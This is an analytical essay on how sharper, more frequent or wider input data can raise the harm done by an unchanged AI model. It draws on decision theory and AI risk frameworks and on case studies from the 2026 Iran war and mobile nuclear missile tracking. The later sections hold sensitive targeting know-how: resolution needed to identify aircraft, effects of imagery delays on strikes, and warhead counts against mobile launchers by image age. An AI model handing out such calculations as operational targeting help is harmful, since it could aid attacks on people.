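# Harms from better input data when the AI model stays the same

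## What changes when a fixed model gets better data

An AI system that finds vehicles in satellite photographs can become more dangerous without any change to its software if the photographs become sharper, arrive more often or cover more ground. A language model that answers questions from a folder of documents can also become more dangerous if a new file lets it answer a question it couldn't answer before.

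An AI model of this type is a large mathematical function whose output, f(x; w), depends on its inputs, x, and its weights, w. The inputs are the data the model receives each time it runs, such as an image, a question or a set of records. The weights are the numbers set during training. A model is fixed if its weights do not change during the period under discussion. An input improvement is a gain in the resolution, timeliness, coverage or relevance of the inputs.

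A model's output causes harm only when a person or another program acts on it. Harm therefore also depends on the setting, meaning who receives the output, what they can do with it, and who is exposed to the result. If z is the true state of the world and s is the setting, expected harm is the average of h(f(x; w), z, s) over the situations in which the system is used, where h measures the damage in each. Fixing the model holds w constant, but x, z and s can still change.

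*A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an AI model, meaning the architecture and weights, from an AI system, which also includes standing prompts and retrieval databases (the document collections that a model searches when it answers). For example, if a model has no skill at cyberattacks, adding the manual for an attack program to its prompt may give the system that skill without changing any weights. For test reporting, *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) similarly separates the identity of the tested system (its architecture, parameters and version) from its operational context, such as tools and computing budget, and from the inputs; a test score applies to the combination of all three.

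### Capability, risk and uplift

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do under stated conditions, including the data and tools it is given. Developers compare the results with capability thresholds, levels of measured ability at which they or a regulator require further safeguards. A risk threshold, by contrast, is a level of expected harm, combining probability and severity, that someone treats as unacceptable. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples from older industries. In American aviation, failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable.

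*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) identifies capability thresholds as the most common approach in the safety frameworks of leading AI companies. Developers use them because estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable and capabilities are easier to test. Koessler and colleagues therefore advise companies to decide first how much risk is too much, then model the paths from capability to harm, and use those models to set the capability thresholds that trigger safeguards.

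Modelling how a capability could lead to harm involves an assumption, often unstated, about what inputs users can get. If better inputs come on the market, that assumption no longer holds, and a model below the capability threshold may now carry more risk than the threshold was meant to allow. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out that the capabilities of advanced systems depend on context, prompting, tools and the other systems around them, and they judge the methods for anticipating misuse immature. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) proposed that developers repeat their risk assessments when significant information about a deployed model's capabilities emerges. Better input data would not necessarily trigger a reassessment under that proposal, because it requires new information about the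 model itself.

Uplift is how much more a person can achieve with the AI system than with the other means already available. Better data can increase harm while reducing uplift. For example, if photographs become so sharp that an analyst can spot a vehicle by eye, the vehicle's crew is in more danger, but the model contributes less. To separate the effect of the data from that of the model, one would compare four situations: a person with the old data, the same person with the new data, and each of these with the model added. If the new data does most of its damage without the model, the model adds little to the harm. If the new data does little damage until the model processes it, perhaps because there is too much for people to look through, the added harm comes from the combination of the two.

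### Three feeds and one detector

A hypothetical fixed detector examines overhead images for one type of vehicle. It raises an alarm in 90% of scenes that contain the vehicle (its hit rate) and in 1% of scenes without it (its false-alarm rate). The vehicle is present in 1 scene out of 10,000.

A million scenes then contain 100 vehicles, of which the detector finds 90. It also raises a false alarm on 1% of the 999,900 empty scenes, or 9,999 times. Its precision, the share of alarms that are right, is therefore 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9%. Its recall, the share of true cases it finds, is 90%.

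Now a second feed covers the same scenes from another satellite, and the operator counts only the scenes where both feeds produce an alarm. The detector finds 81 vehicles this way (90% of 90%), but the false alarms drop to about 100 (1% of 1%), so about 45% of the shared alarms are correct. When a third feed is added and all three must produce an alarm, the detector finds 73 vehicles with one false alarm, and precision reaches 99%. Each agreeing alarm multiplies the odds of a real vehicle by 90, the ratio of the hit rate to the false-alarm rate, so three alarms raise the odds from 1:9,999 to about 73:1.

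| Rule for raising an alarm | Vehicles found, of 100 | False alarms per million scenes | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feed | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 90% |
| Two feeds, both agree | 81 | 100 | 45% | 81% |
| Three feeds, all agree | 73 | 1 | 99% | 73% |
| Three feeds, at least two agree | 97 | 298 | 25% | 97% |

Tested on single images, the detector would have a 90% hit rate and a 1% false-alarm rate both before and after the new satellites. But the operator, who once had about ten thousand alarms to check, now has 74. Recall also falls, from 90% with one feed to 81% with two and 73% with three, because requiring all feeds to agree discards every vehicle that any one of them misses. This hardly matters to an attacker content to destroy some of the vehicles, but it may be decisive for one who must find them all.

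All of this assumes that the feeds err independently, meaning that, given what is in the scene, a mistake on one feed doesn't make a mistake on another more likely. That assumption is less likely to hold with a fixed model, because the same weights process every feed, and a tractor that resembles the vehicle from one satellite probably resembles it from the next. Suppose 1 in 100 of the original false alarms comes from look-alikes that trigger the detector every time. About 100 empty scenes per million now trigger all three feeds, and the precision of a unanimous alarm falls from 99% to 42%. If the share is 1 in 10, precision is 7%. If the feeds repeat one another's hits and errors exactly, precision stays at 0.9% and the extra satellites add nothing. Shared misses make recall fall less steeply than the table suggests, because every feed misses a vehicle under a roof.

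### Blackwell's theorem

Statisticians have long asked whether more data can make a decision worse. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) defines an "experiment" as any source of observations whose probabilities depend on the unknown state of the world. Experiment A is more informative than experiment B if, for any set of available actions and any losses that follow from them, the user can attain with A any expected losses attainable with B.

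One way to establish this is to show that someone with the results of A could produce results like those of B by adding random noise, without knowing the true state. For example, a photograph is more informative than a blurred copy because anyone with the photograph can blur it. The holder of A can add the noise and then do whatever the holder of B would have done, and so can do at least as well. Blackwell proved in 1951 that this noise condition is sufficient, and that it is also necessary when there are only two possible states. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) shows that, for two states, the comparison reduces to two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. In the vehicle example, A is at least as good as B if its hit rate is at least as high at every false-alarm rate.

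Blackwell showed that replacing each of several independent feeds with a more informative one makes the whole set more informative. But many pairs of sources can't be ranked this way. A sharp image of a small area is more useful than a coarse image of a large one for some decisions and less useful for others.

The theorem assumes a decision-maker who chooses the best action for every observation. Three feeds contain all the information in one, so an operator who can choose the alarm rule cannot do worse with three. The two-out-of-three rule, for example, has higher precision and recall than a single feed. But an operator who must wait for all three feeds to agree misses 17 more vehicles than with one feed. If misses are the more serious error, the extra feeds have harmed that operator.

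### Where the guarantee stops

A fixed model applies the same rule to new data, without adjusting it. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) shows when more information can increase the expected loss under such a rule. Let b be the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign to the possible states after seeing the data, and let r(b) be the expected loss when a given rule acts on b. More information never raises the expected loss under that rule if and only if r is concave, which means that its graph never dips below a straight line drawn between two of its points. The best possible rule always has a concave r, but other rules may not.

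The operator with two agreeing feeds believes there is a 45% chance that the vehicle is real. Suppose that striking an empty scene means a loss of 10 units, missing a vehicle means a loss of 1, and the operator strikes whenever a vehicle is more likely than not. At 45% the operator doesn't strike, and the expected loss is 0.45. A weak third source then raises the belief to 60% half the time and lowers it to 30% the other half. At 60% the operator strikes, with an expected loss of 4 (a 40% chance of losing 10). At 30% the operator holds fire, with an expected loss of 0.3. The average is 2.15, almost five times the expected loss without the third source. With these losses, a strike makes sense only above 91%, so an optimal operator would hold fire whatever the third source showed, and the expected loss would stay at 0.45.

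The exact condition covers rules that use the data only through such probabilities, and a neural network reading raw pixels may not be one of them. Iqbal and Rainforth therefore also tested frozen image classifiers. A noisy sensor measured handwritten digits, and a program divided a limited budget of precision among 196 blocks of each image. One classifier had been trained mostly on images with the top of the digit measured precisely, and another on images with the bottom half measured precisely. Accuracy was highest at every budget when the measurements were chosen for the classifier being used. It was lower when they were chosen for the other classifier, or to carry as much information about the digit as possible. These gaps were widest when precision was scarce and narrowed as the budget grew. The experiment is evidence that a fixed model can waste good data, but it does not show that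 a larger budget can lower accuracy.

Sharper satellite images could cause the same mismatch. In images with one-metre pixels, a truck is perhaps six pixels long, and a detector trained on them learns to recognise trucks at that scale. At ten centimetres per pixel, the same truck is sixty pixels long and shows detail that the training images never contained. An operator can shrink the new images to the old scale, which makes them look familiar to the detector but loses much of the benefit of the sharper data. *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (2023) supports a similar concern about reasoners in general. It shows that a reasoner who always prefers more information, and for whom there is always some decision in which strictly more information helps, must update beliefs by Bayes' rule. Few trained models are guaranteed to do so.

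Blackwell's guarantee has another gap, which matters more for the study of harm, because it covers only the losses of the person who holds the data. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, more information cannot hurt the player who receives it, as *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) confirms, so it cannot help the opponent. The guarantee therefore holds for an attacker who uses sharper images well, even though the people under attack are harmed.

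Outside zero-sum games, extra information can hurt some or all players, sometimes including the one who receives it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) describes two producers of the same good. If they choose their quantities simultaneously, they earn equal profits. If one can observe the other's choice before deciding, and the other knows this, the observed producer makes more, leaving less demand for the observer. With a price of 12 minus total output and no costs, the observed producer's profit rises from 16 to 18, while the observer's falls from 16 to 9. Better data can change what other people do, and testing the model on its own will not detect this.

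### Four kinds of better data

Sharper data carries more detail in each observation. For overhead images, the usual measure is ground sample distance, the width on the ground that one pixel covers. A smaller distance means a sharper image. If the model can use the detail, its hit rate rises or its false-alarm rate falls.

More timely data may leave both rates unchanged, but it makes a correct answer more useful. A vehicle that has driven off since the last image could be anywhere within a circle whose area grows with the square of the elapsed time. Halving the time between successive images of the same place (the revisit interval) therefore cuts the area to search to a quarter.

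Wider coverage means more places, people or records. If the detector searches ten times as much ground and vehicles are equally rare there, it finds ten times as many vehicles and raises ten times as many false alarms, so precision stays at 0.9%. Wider coverage has a larger effect when the additional records describe things the data already covers, because the records can then confirm one another, as the three feeds did.

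More relevant data bears more directly on the question. A tip might narrow the search to a district where 1 scene in 100 contains a vehicle. An alarm from a single feed is then right 48% of the time, slightly more often than when two feeds agreed in the search of the whole country, and recall within the district is still 90%. Language models get more relevant data mainly through retrieval augmentation, in which a search finds documents and adds them to the model's input when it answers.

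Retraining differs from improving the input because it changes the weights, w. Giving a model more computing time is also different, since it lets the model take more steps or make more attempts with the same weights and data. New instructions are harder to classify. They arrive as part of x, but an instruction to reason step by step adds no fact about the world, so it seems sensible to separate it from data that does. Some prompts both instruct and inform. The attack manual in the example from Sharkey and colleagues is technically a prompt, but it supplies information, so it counts as an input improvement. Tools are also hard to classify, since a web browser brings in new data and also lets a system act. Developers have measured large gains from tools and prompting alone, which is another reason to record which of these changed.

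### Affordances

Sharkey and colleagues, most of them at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, define a system's affordances as the resources and opportunities it has for influencing the world, such as an internet connection. Its absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any conceivable affordances. Its contextual capabilities are what it can do with its current affordances. Its reachable capabilities also include what it could do after using its current affordances to obtain others. In their example, a language model cannot add two six-digit numbers but can use its browser to find a calculator online.

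In this scheme, better data can be either an affordance or part of the system itself. Access to a live image feed is an affordance, so it expands the contextual and reachable capabilities but not the absolute ones. A retrieval database is part of the system, so changing it can change the absolute capabilities even though the weights stay constant. One archive of photographs might therefore belong in either category, depending on whether an engineer has loaded it into the system or left it outside for the system to query. Sharkey and colleagues want audits both when affordances change and when databases do, so the practical advice is much the same.

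Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), also at Apollo Research, later added permissions as a separate category from affordances. For example, an assistant's connection to a hospital's patient records is an affordance, and a rule limiting it to the current patient's file is a permission. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) propose a framework from Singapore for governing AI agents in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*. They use "affordances" much more broadly, to include the agent's language model, instructions and memory. The narrower sense is more useful for a fixed model because it separates the unchanged model from its changing surroundings.

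How often auditors need to check the data depends on how it arrives. Sharkey and colleagues note that auditors can check a database once if it was compiled in advance, but need to keep checking one that grows as the system runs. A live satellite feed presents the same difficulty because new images arrive every day and there is no release date to prompt anyone to test the model again.

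## Satellite images and AI analysis in the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel opened an air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by firing missiles and drones at American bases around the Persian Gulf. Commercial satellites photographed the bases before, during and after the attacks. A Chinese company posted pictures of the bases online, in which software had labelled the aircraft and air defences. Iran had also bought a satellite whose images were about ten times as sharp as those from its best earlier military satellite. American imaging companies delayed releasing their own pictures and later withheld them. If better images can make an unchanged AI system more dangerous, the effect is likely to be visible in this war.

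### Pixels on the target

Each pixel of an overhead image records the average colour or brightness of a patch of ground as wide as the ground sample distance. Anything much smaller than the patch blends into its surroundings, so the number of pixels across an object limits how much of its shape the image can show.

The number of pixels an object spans is its length divided by the ground sample distance. A fighter jet 19 metres long spans about 6 pixels at 3 metres, 38 at half a metre and 63 at 0.3 metres. Going from 3 metres to half a metre puts 36 times as many pixels on the aircraft, because the image gains detail in both directions. An analyst can see at 6 pixels that something is parked on the tarmac, and at 38 can make out the wings, tail and engines well enough to tell a fighter from a transport plane.

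Van Etten (2018), in *You Only Look Twice*, measured how much image resolution matters to a detector. He started with aerial photographs of cars at 0.15 metres per pixel, then blurred and shrank them to make twelve coarser sets, the coarsest at 3 metres per pixel. He scored the results with F1, a number between 0 and 1 that is high only when precision and recall are both high.

Van Etten ran one detector, trained only on 0.3-metre images, on all the sets without changing its weights. Its score peaked at about 0.9 on the 0.3-metre images. It fell rapidly on coarser images and somewhat on the 0.15-metre images, even though these contained more detail. Van Etten then trained a separate detector for each of the thirteen resolutions. These scored 0.92 at 0.15 metres, 0.87 at 0.6 metres (where a car is about five pixels long) and 0.27 at 3 metres (where it is one pixel).

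Only the unchanged detector isolates the effect of the data. Its performance improved greatly as the images approached the sharpness it had trained on, then fell slightly as they became sharper still. The retrained detectors show that the sharpest images contained more useful information than the unchanged detector could use. Shrinking the sharper images would avoid the loss, and *Do Satellite Tasks Need Special Pretraining?* (2025) calls that fix trivial. A developer can also train a detector on photographs from aircraft before any satellite is that sharp. The detector will then perform poorly on satellite images until sharper ones arrive, when it will improve without further work.

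*GEO-Bench-2* (2025), a set of tests for models that interpret satellite data, supports the first half of Van Etten's result. Its developers trained models on images at their original resolution and lowered the resolution of only the images used for validation and testing. Scores tended to fall for all the models, though only slightly on some datasets.

Other experiments retrain the detector at every resolution, so they show how much information the images contain, not how a fixed model would perform on them. In *From Pixels to Planes*, Ciolino and Maddox (2024) did this for 120 types of aircraft at resolutions from 0.3 to 2.4 metres and concluded that most types need 0.86 metres or better. At 1.2 metres, accuracy fell substantially for aircraft with wingspans under 20 metres, while large transports stayed fairly easy to recognise. At 0.86 metres, an F-16 fighter is less than 12 pixels from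 wingtip to wingtip. That is more than the five pixels that were enough for cars, probably because the detector had to name the type of aircraft as well as find it.

Image quality depends on blur and noise as well as ground sample distance. *Raw Imagery Impacting Your AI* (2026) reports tests of three small ship detectors on images with varying amounts of blur and noise. Increasing the ground sample distance from 1 metre to 2 metres lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, typically by several percentage points. Moderate blur or noise had little effect, but severe blur and noise together lowered accuracy a lot. The researchers retrained each detector only once for each setting, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

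Results are less consistent for larger models that answer questions about images. *One Adapter, Every Resolution* (2026) reports the accuracy of four unchanged models by image sharpness. GeoLLaVA-8K answered 58% of questions correctly on images with a resolution finer than half a metre and 46% on the coarsest images. Qwen3-VL-8B did worst on the sharpest images, at 47% against 51% on the others. But the images at each level of sharpness came from a different collection, so the questions may have been harder in some collections than in others.

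### MizarVision's labelled images

MizarVision is a company in Hangzhou, founded in 2021 and 5.5% state-owned, whose software finds and labels military equipment in satellite images. In February 2026 it focused increasingly on American forces in the Middle East. Zwartz and Calderwood (2026) reconstructed the sequence of events for ABC News in Australia in *US Intelligence Says Chinese Satellite Imagery of Bases Is Helping Iran*. In the week before the war, the company posted analysed images of Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia at least half a dozen times on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The post on 24 February showed the positions of Patriot air defence systems, and the post on 27 February showed the positions of dozens of aircraft. The war began the next day. Less than 48 hours after the 27 February post, Iranian fire hit the base and seriously wounded an American service member,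 who later died in hospital.

The posts continued during the war. On 13 March the company announced that Chinese satellites had photographed American F-22 fighters at an Israeli air base for the first time. It labelled specific types of aircraft, ships, radars and air defences. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces* reports that images credited to the firm showed counts of aircraft by type at bases in Israel, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, and tracked two American carrier groups towards the region.

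A source in the US Defense Intelligence Agency told Zwartz and Calderwood that the Pentagon believes Iran's Revolutionary Guard uses these images to help select targets. The source said the Guard monitored the posts, and that particular equipment identified in them later came under attack. A second American official confirmed the classified assessment, but the evidence behind it is not public. The timing is consistent with the claim but doesn't prove it, since Prince Sultan was an obvious target for Iran even without the posts.

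Other American officials and experts disagree about how serious the threat is. Some analysts told The Philadelphia Inquirer that such firms may overstate what they can do. MizarVision says it tracked the American build-up "months in advance" of the capture of Venezuela's president, yet the operation caught Beijing by surprise.

The US government sanctioned MizarVision and two Chinese satellite companies, The Earth Eye and Chang Guang, on 8 May. The US State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says MizarVision published open-source images of American military activity. It accuses The Earth Eye of providing images to Iran, and Chang Guang of photographing American and allied facilities in response to Iranian requests.

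MizarVision does not disclose where its images come from. Some appear to be commercial images from Airbus and the American company Vantor (formerly Maxar). Vantor told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it sells nothing to Chinese entities. Planet Labs, another American imaging company, said that MizarVision was not a client and that the wartime images had not come from its satellites. Ryan Fedasiuk, an analyst who follows such firms, believes that MizarVision buys many images from China's Jilin satellites. Jilin images are sharp enough for the purpose. Those in *Object Detection in Aerial Images* (2021), a collection for training detectors, have a ground sample distance of 0.72 metres, so a 19-metre fighter is 26 pixels long.

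MizarVision has also not disclosed its models. Outsiders do not know when it trained them, how often they err, or whether it changed them between February and the later posts. The public evidence therefore does not separate the effects of better data from those of better models. The company may have acquired sharper or more frequent images, improved its detector, or used its existing tools on more American bases. The distinction hardly matters to an Iranian planner, because a picture with the Patriot batteries already marked is better input than one without.

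### Iran's own satellite

A day after the first ABC report, *Chinese AI Helping Iran Target US Forces with 'Incredible Precision'* (Zwartz, 2026) quoted Fedasiuk as saying that Iran lacked robust access to satellites and that MizarVision gave it this capability. Fedasiuk had not seen the classified assessment. Nine days later, the Financial Times used leaked Iranian military documents to show that the Revolutionary Guard already had its own satellite that could take sharp images. The Irish Times also published the investigation, as *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases* (2026).

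The Chinese company Earth Eye made the satellite, TEE-01B, and transferred control to the Guard in late 2024, after launch. The Guard agreed to pay about $36.6 million. Its best previous military satellite, Noor-3, had a resolution of about 5 metres. At that resolution a fighter is four pixels long, which is too coarse to identify aircraft. TEE-01B has a resolution of about half a metre, which makes the same fighter 38 pixels long. It photographed Prince Sultan Air Base on 13, 14 and 15 March. On 14 March President Trump confirmed that Iran had hit American planes there. The attack damaged five refuelling aircraft.

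This is the war's clearest case of better input data, and the Financial Times investigation mentions no AI model in connection with it. A trained person can find and count large aircraft in a half-metre image by eye, so a model that labels the image adds little. Labels would help more if Iran had more bases to watch than its analysts could cover, but there are no public figures on how long the analysts took with or without labels.

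On 17 July, Iranian ballistic missiles hit a housing area at Muwaffaq Salti Air Base in Jordan and killed three American soldiers. In September, The Wall Street Journal reported that Iran had obtained high-resolution images of the base from Chinese sources before and after the attack, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Chinese sources gave satellite imagery to Iran for strikes on US bases*. American officials also told the Journal that Iranian accuracy appeared to improve over the summer. A White House official replied that no outside help had improved Iran's ability to hit American targets.

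Images were at most one of several causes. Former officials and analysts also pointed to human informants and Russian support. Kornaraki (2026), relaying a CNN report in HuffPost Greece, describes Russian satellite passes over 46 sites, including an American base that Iran later struck. Iranian crews may also have improved with practice. Attributing the gain to the images would require knowing which targets Iran chose with them and which it would have chosen without them.

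### How American companies withheld their images

Planet Labs operates more than two hundred satellites, which can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day. No other commercial operator does so as often. *Blind Spots* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review investigation, traces how the company restricted access to its images. On 6 March it announced a 96-hour delay for new images of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones. Within a week it had lengthened the delay to 14 days and extended it to all of Iran and to nearby allied bases. Planet said it wanted to prevent adversaries from using the images to attack allied personnel and civilians.

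On 4 April the delay became an indefinite hold on images taken from 8 March onward. Planet told customers that the US government had asked all satellite imaging companies to voluntarily withhold images of the area. Planet promised case-by-case exceptions for urgent needs or in the public interest. In early July, SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported that Planet had restored its Middle East images.

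Vantor instead limited who could request new images or buy old ones of areas where American and allied forces were operating, according to CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026). The company had restricted pictures of American bases for years and said no government had ordered its decisions.

The government could have ordered companies to withhold images. Since 1992, every imaging company based in the United States has needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, and the licences include a provision, known as shutter control, that allows such orders for national security. CJR reports that the government has never formally used it. In October 2001 the Pentagon instead bought all the available time over Afghanistan on the only commercial satellite that could photograph the country at high resolution. A 2020 revision of the rules requires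 any restriction to cover the smallest area and last the shortest time necessary. A voluntary request does not have to meet that test. In Ballinger and Toombs (2026), *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See*, a New York Times opinion video, Ollie Ballinger, a researcher who works with satellite images, points out that companies have a strong reason to comply because the government is their largest customer.

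The limits returned in the autumn. On 12 November, *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026) summarised the video's account of restrictions over wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where no American forces are officially stationed. On 30 November, Euronews' Hungarian-language report *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) confirmed that Planet had limited its Middle East images at Washington's request. The restriction also covers Gaza and southern Lebanon, where the images help to assess civilian damage.

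Congress may make such controls more permanent. The House Intelligence Committee has asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate the commercial imaging industry, especially companies that regularly supply the government. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026), a Russian-language summary of New York Times reporting, the plan's supporters want tighter control over what these companies sell worldwide. As of early December, the committee had only requested the plan.

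### What a delay protects

Delaying the images controls the input to every system that uses them without changing any model, and it works equally well against a human analyst. The images are just as sharp and cover the same area, but they are older when they arrive, so the delay's usefulness depends on how long an image remains useful for an attack.

Sam Lair, who studies weapons proliferation at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay solves the targeting problem and doubted that the indefinite hold did. Lair is probably right about targets that move. Gus McLachlan, a retired Australian major general with a financial interest in a company that makes defences against drones, warned in Zwartz that Iran could now attack any object left in one place for 24 hours. If 24 hours is about right, a two-week-old picture is of little use for hitting a parked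 aircraft, and even the original 96-hour delay would have made most such attacks fail.

A 14-day delay would not have hidden the housing area in Jordan, because the buildings would have been in the same place two weeks later. Withholding new images indefinitely would not have hidden it either if older ones remained on sale, so Vantor's limits on buying old images are more relevant for fixed targets.

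Nicole Grajewski, an expert on Iran at Sciences Po, told the Financial Times that the Guard also uses satellites to check whether its strikes succeeded. A two-week delay in releasing images does not prevent this, because a two-week-old picture still shows which hangars burned down. An indefinite hold does keep those images from the Guard, but Iran had others in this war. Within days of the July attack, it published images of the damage that were more detailed than the commercial ones the Wall Street Journal had examined.

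The restrictions also hindered journalists. Benjamin Strick, an investigator who works with public images, told CJR that independent checks matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while the facts are still in dispute. Even the 96-hour delay is longer than that. Recent images are useful to both missile crews and reporters, so a delay long enough to protect aircraft also prevents early checks on official accounts.

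Reporters found partial substitutes for recent American satellite images. A Washington Post investigation in May counted at least 228 damaged structures and pieces of equipment across 15 American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged. The newspaper found 128 satellite images released by Iranian state-affiliated media and checked 109 of them against coarser pictures from Europe's public Copernicus satellites, according to *The Gulf states did not buy imagery independence* (Kelevitch, 2026). CJR adds that older Planet images showed ten damaged structures that did not appear in the Iranian pictures. The Post could establish that the damage was real, but with recent American images it could have described the damage more precisely.

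Iran also had substitutes for American pictures, which weakens the case for withholding them. It had TEE-01B and, according to American officials, Chinese suppliers and Russian help. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any American company. Kevin O'Connell, who has led the US Office of Space Commerce, likewise argues in NEWSru.co.il that China can easily supply its own pictures of the same places.

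The substitutes may still be worse than the images Planet withheld. A single satellite cannot photograph every base each day, and MizarVision's apparent use of Western images suggests that it found them useful. Withholding Planet's images could have slowed Iran or raised its costs, but there is no public measurement of either effect. On the available evidence, any protection probably came mostly from the 14-day delay, while the indefinite hold added little and deprived journalists of images for months.

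### The Minab school strike

In the first hours of the war, a missile strike badly damaged a girls' school in Minab, southern Iran. Iran says 175 people died. The strike also destroyed buildings in a neighbouring compound of the Revolutionary Guard's navy. CBS News reported that a preliminary assessment found that American forces were probably responsible.

According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026), press accounts citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, American forces were using the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that draws on satellite and drone images, radar signals and intercepted communications. Outlook India reported in September that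 Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault.

If outdated intelligence was a cause, fresher data in the American system might have saved the school in Minab. A model can classify every building correctly from the records it receives and still recommend a school as a target if those records describe an earlier use of the site. Retraining the model would not correct that mistake, but a current description of the building could. Better input to the Iranian system, however, increased the danger to the soldiers in Jordan.

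However, fresh data helps only if someone uses it. If the press accounts of ignored warnings are right, people who could have acted already had some of the necessary information. The pace of the campaign also left little time for checking. By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. Even with an up-to-date image of each target, a person or another program would have had to compare it with the target list before the strike.

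The Pentagon initially disputed responsibility for the strike, but within days several news organisations had used satellite images to show that it was probably American. Planet's photographs, taken before its restrictions began, showed the destroyed compound and a hole in the roof of another building. If the strike had come on 9 March, Planet's pictures of the school would have fallen under the indefinite hold, and reporters would have had to wait until July to see them unless the company made an exception.

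## Finding mobile nuclear missiles with more frequent images

The air bases in the Iran war did not move, so even a day-old image could help an attacker. Nuclear missiles carried on trucks are harder to attack because their location changes. More frequent images make the missiles easier to follow, even if the images are no sharper and the software that analyzes them stays the same.

A state can deter a nuclear attack if enough of its own weapons would survive one to strike back, which strategists call a second-strike capability. The political scientist Daryl Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, gives three reasons why nuclear weapons suit this purpose: they are small enough to hide, a few survivors can do terrible damage, and missile defences can't stop them all. An attacker therefore has to find nearly all of the weapons. States hide some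 in submarines, which satellites can barely detect. A submarine moving slowly at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable waves on the surface, according to *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024). Other missiles travel on mobile launchers, heavy vehicles that can park almost anywhere, raise the missile and fire it. A launcher is easy to destroy, so it survives only if the attacker doesn't know where it is.

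### How the search area shrinks

A launcher driving at 40 km/h covers 240 km in six hours. If a satellite last photographed it six hours ago, it could be anywhere within a circle of that radius, an area of about 181,000 square km. If the last image is 15 minutes old, the radius is 10 km and the area is about 314 square km. The area is πv²t², where v is the launcher's speed and t is the time since the last image, so taking images 24 times as often cuts the area to 1/576.

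An attacker gains less than this because the launcher keeps moving while the attacking missile is in the air. *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles* (Li 2007) assumes a flight time of 14 minutes from an American submarine 4,000 km away. It also takes into account that the attacker needs to hit only the roads inside the circle. China had about 0.17 km of standard road per square km, and one 100-kiloton warhead would destroy a launcher anywhere along 5.75 km of road. Even if the attacker knew the launcher's exact position when it fired the missile, destroying the launcher would take about 8 warheads, or 16 where the roads are so dense that the warheads must cover the whole circle.

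The same method works for older images. The table adds the 14-minute flight to the age of the image and uses Li's figures for roads and warheads.

| Age of the last image at firing | Radius | Area (square km) | Warheads per launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 249 km | 195,000 | 5,800 |
| 1 hour | 49 km | 7,600 | 230 |
| 15 minutes | 19 km | 1,200 | 35 |
| None (continuous view) | 9 km | 270 | 8 |

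These figures are somewhat too high because roads bend, so a launcher rarely reaches the edge of the circle. They still show that the attack is impossible with six-hour-old images. Li assumed 20 launchers and counted 1,632 American submarine warheads of this type, which would be enough for all 20 if every image were less than about half an hour old. China has built up its nuclear forces since then, and each additional launcher would require more warheads.

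### Picking the launcher out of the traffic

A smaller search area also contains fewer other vehicles that the model could mistake for a launcher. Fetter and Sankaran point out that a model that mistakes only 0.01% of other vehicles for launchers could produce about 100 false targets for every real one. If those 100 are spread evenly over the 181,000 square km and the model always recognises the real launcher, its precision is about 1%. In the circle of 314 square km, the same model produces 0.17 false targets on average, so its precision is about 85%.

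This calculation starts from a confirmed sighting, and getting one may require searching the whole country. Photographing each of China's roughly ten million square km once every two hours would produce 120 million pictures a day. At ten seconds per picture, checking them would take about 42,000 analysts working eight-hour days. But if someone saw the launcher 15 minutes ago, four analysts could check the surrounding 314 square km in 13 minutes. The model is therefore essential for finding a launcher, but following it depends mostly on frequent images.

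Following a launcher is also difficult, because each new image is another chance to lose it. An image every 15 minutes makes 96 images a day. If the model picks out the right truck in 99% of images, and its errors are independent, it has a 38% chance of following one launcher for a whole day without a mistake.

A larger constellation also photographs the ground from more angles, and a fixed model may have been trained on only some of them. Fetter and Sankaran describe an experimental US Air Force program that learned to recognise a missile from data taken at an oblique angle. On data taken from nearly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time but reported a success rate of 90%. Van Etten's unchanged car detector also lost accuracy on unfamiliar images, but the Air Force program was more dangerous because its users had no warning that it was failing.

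### Cloud, darkness and radar

Optical satellites need daylight and fairly clear skies. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that both conditions hold for about 30% of all hours over land. In hourly weather records for 2021, they found only 64 hours when four American submarine and bomber bases were all visible at the same time. An attacker who must find every launcher at once cannot wait for the whole country to be clear, and launcher crews can choose to move under cloud.

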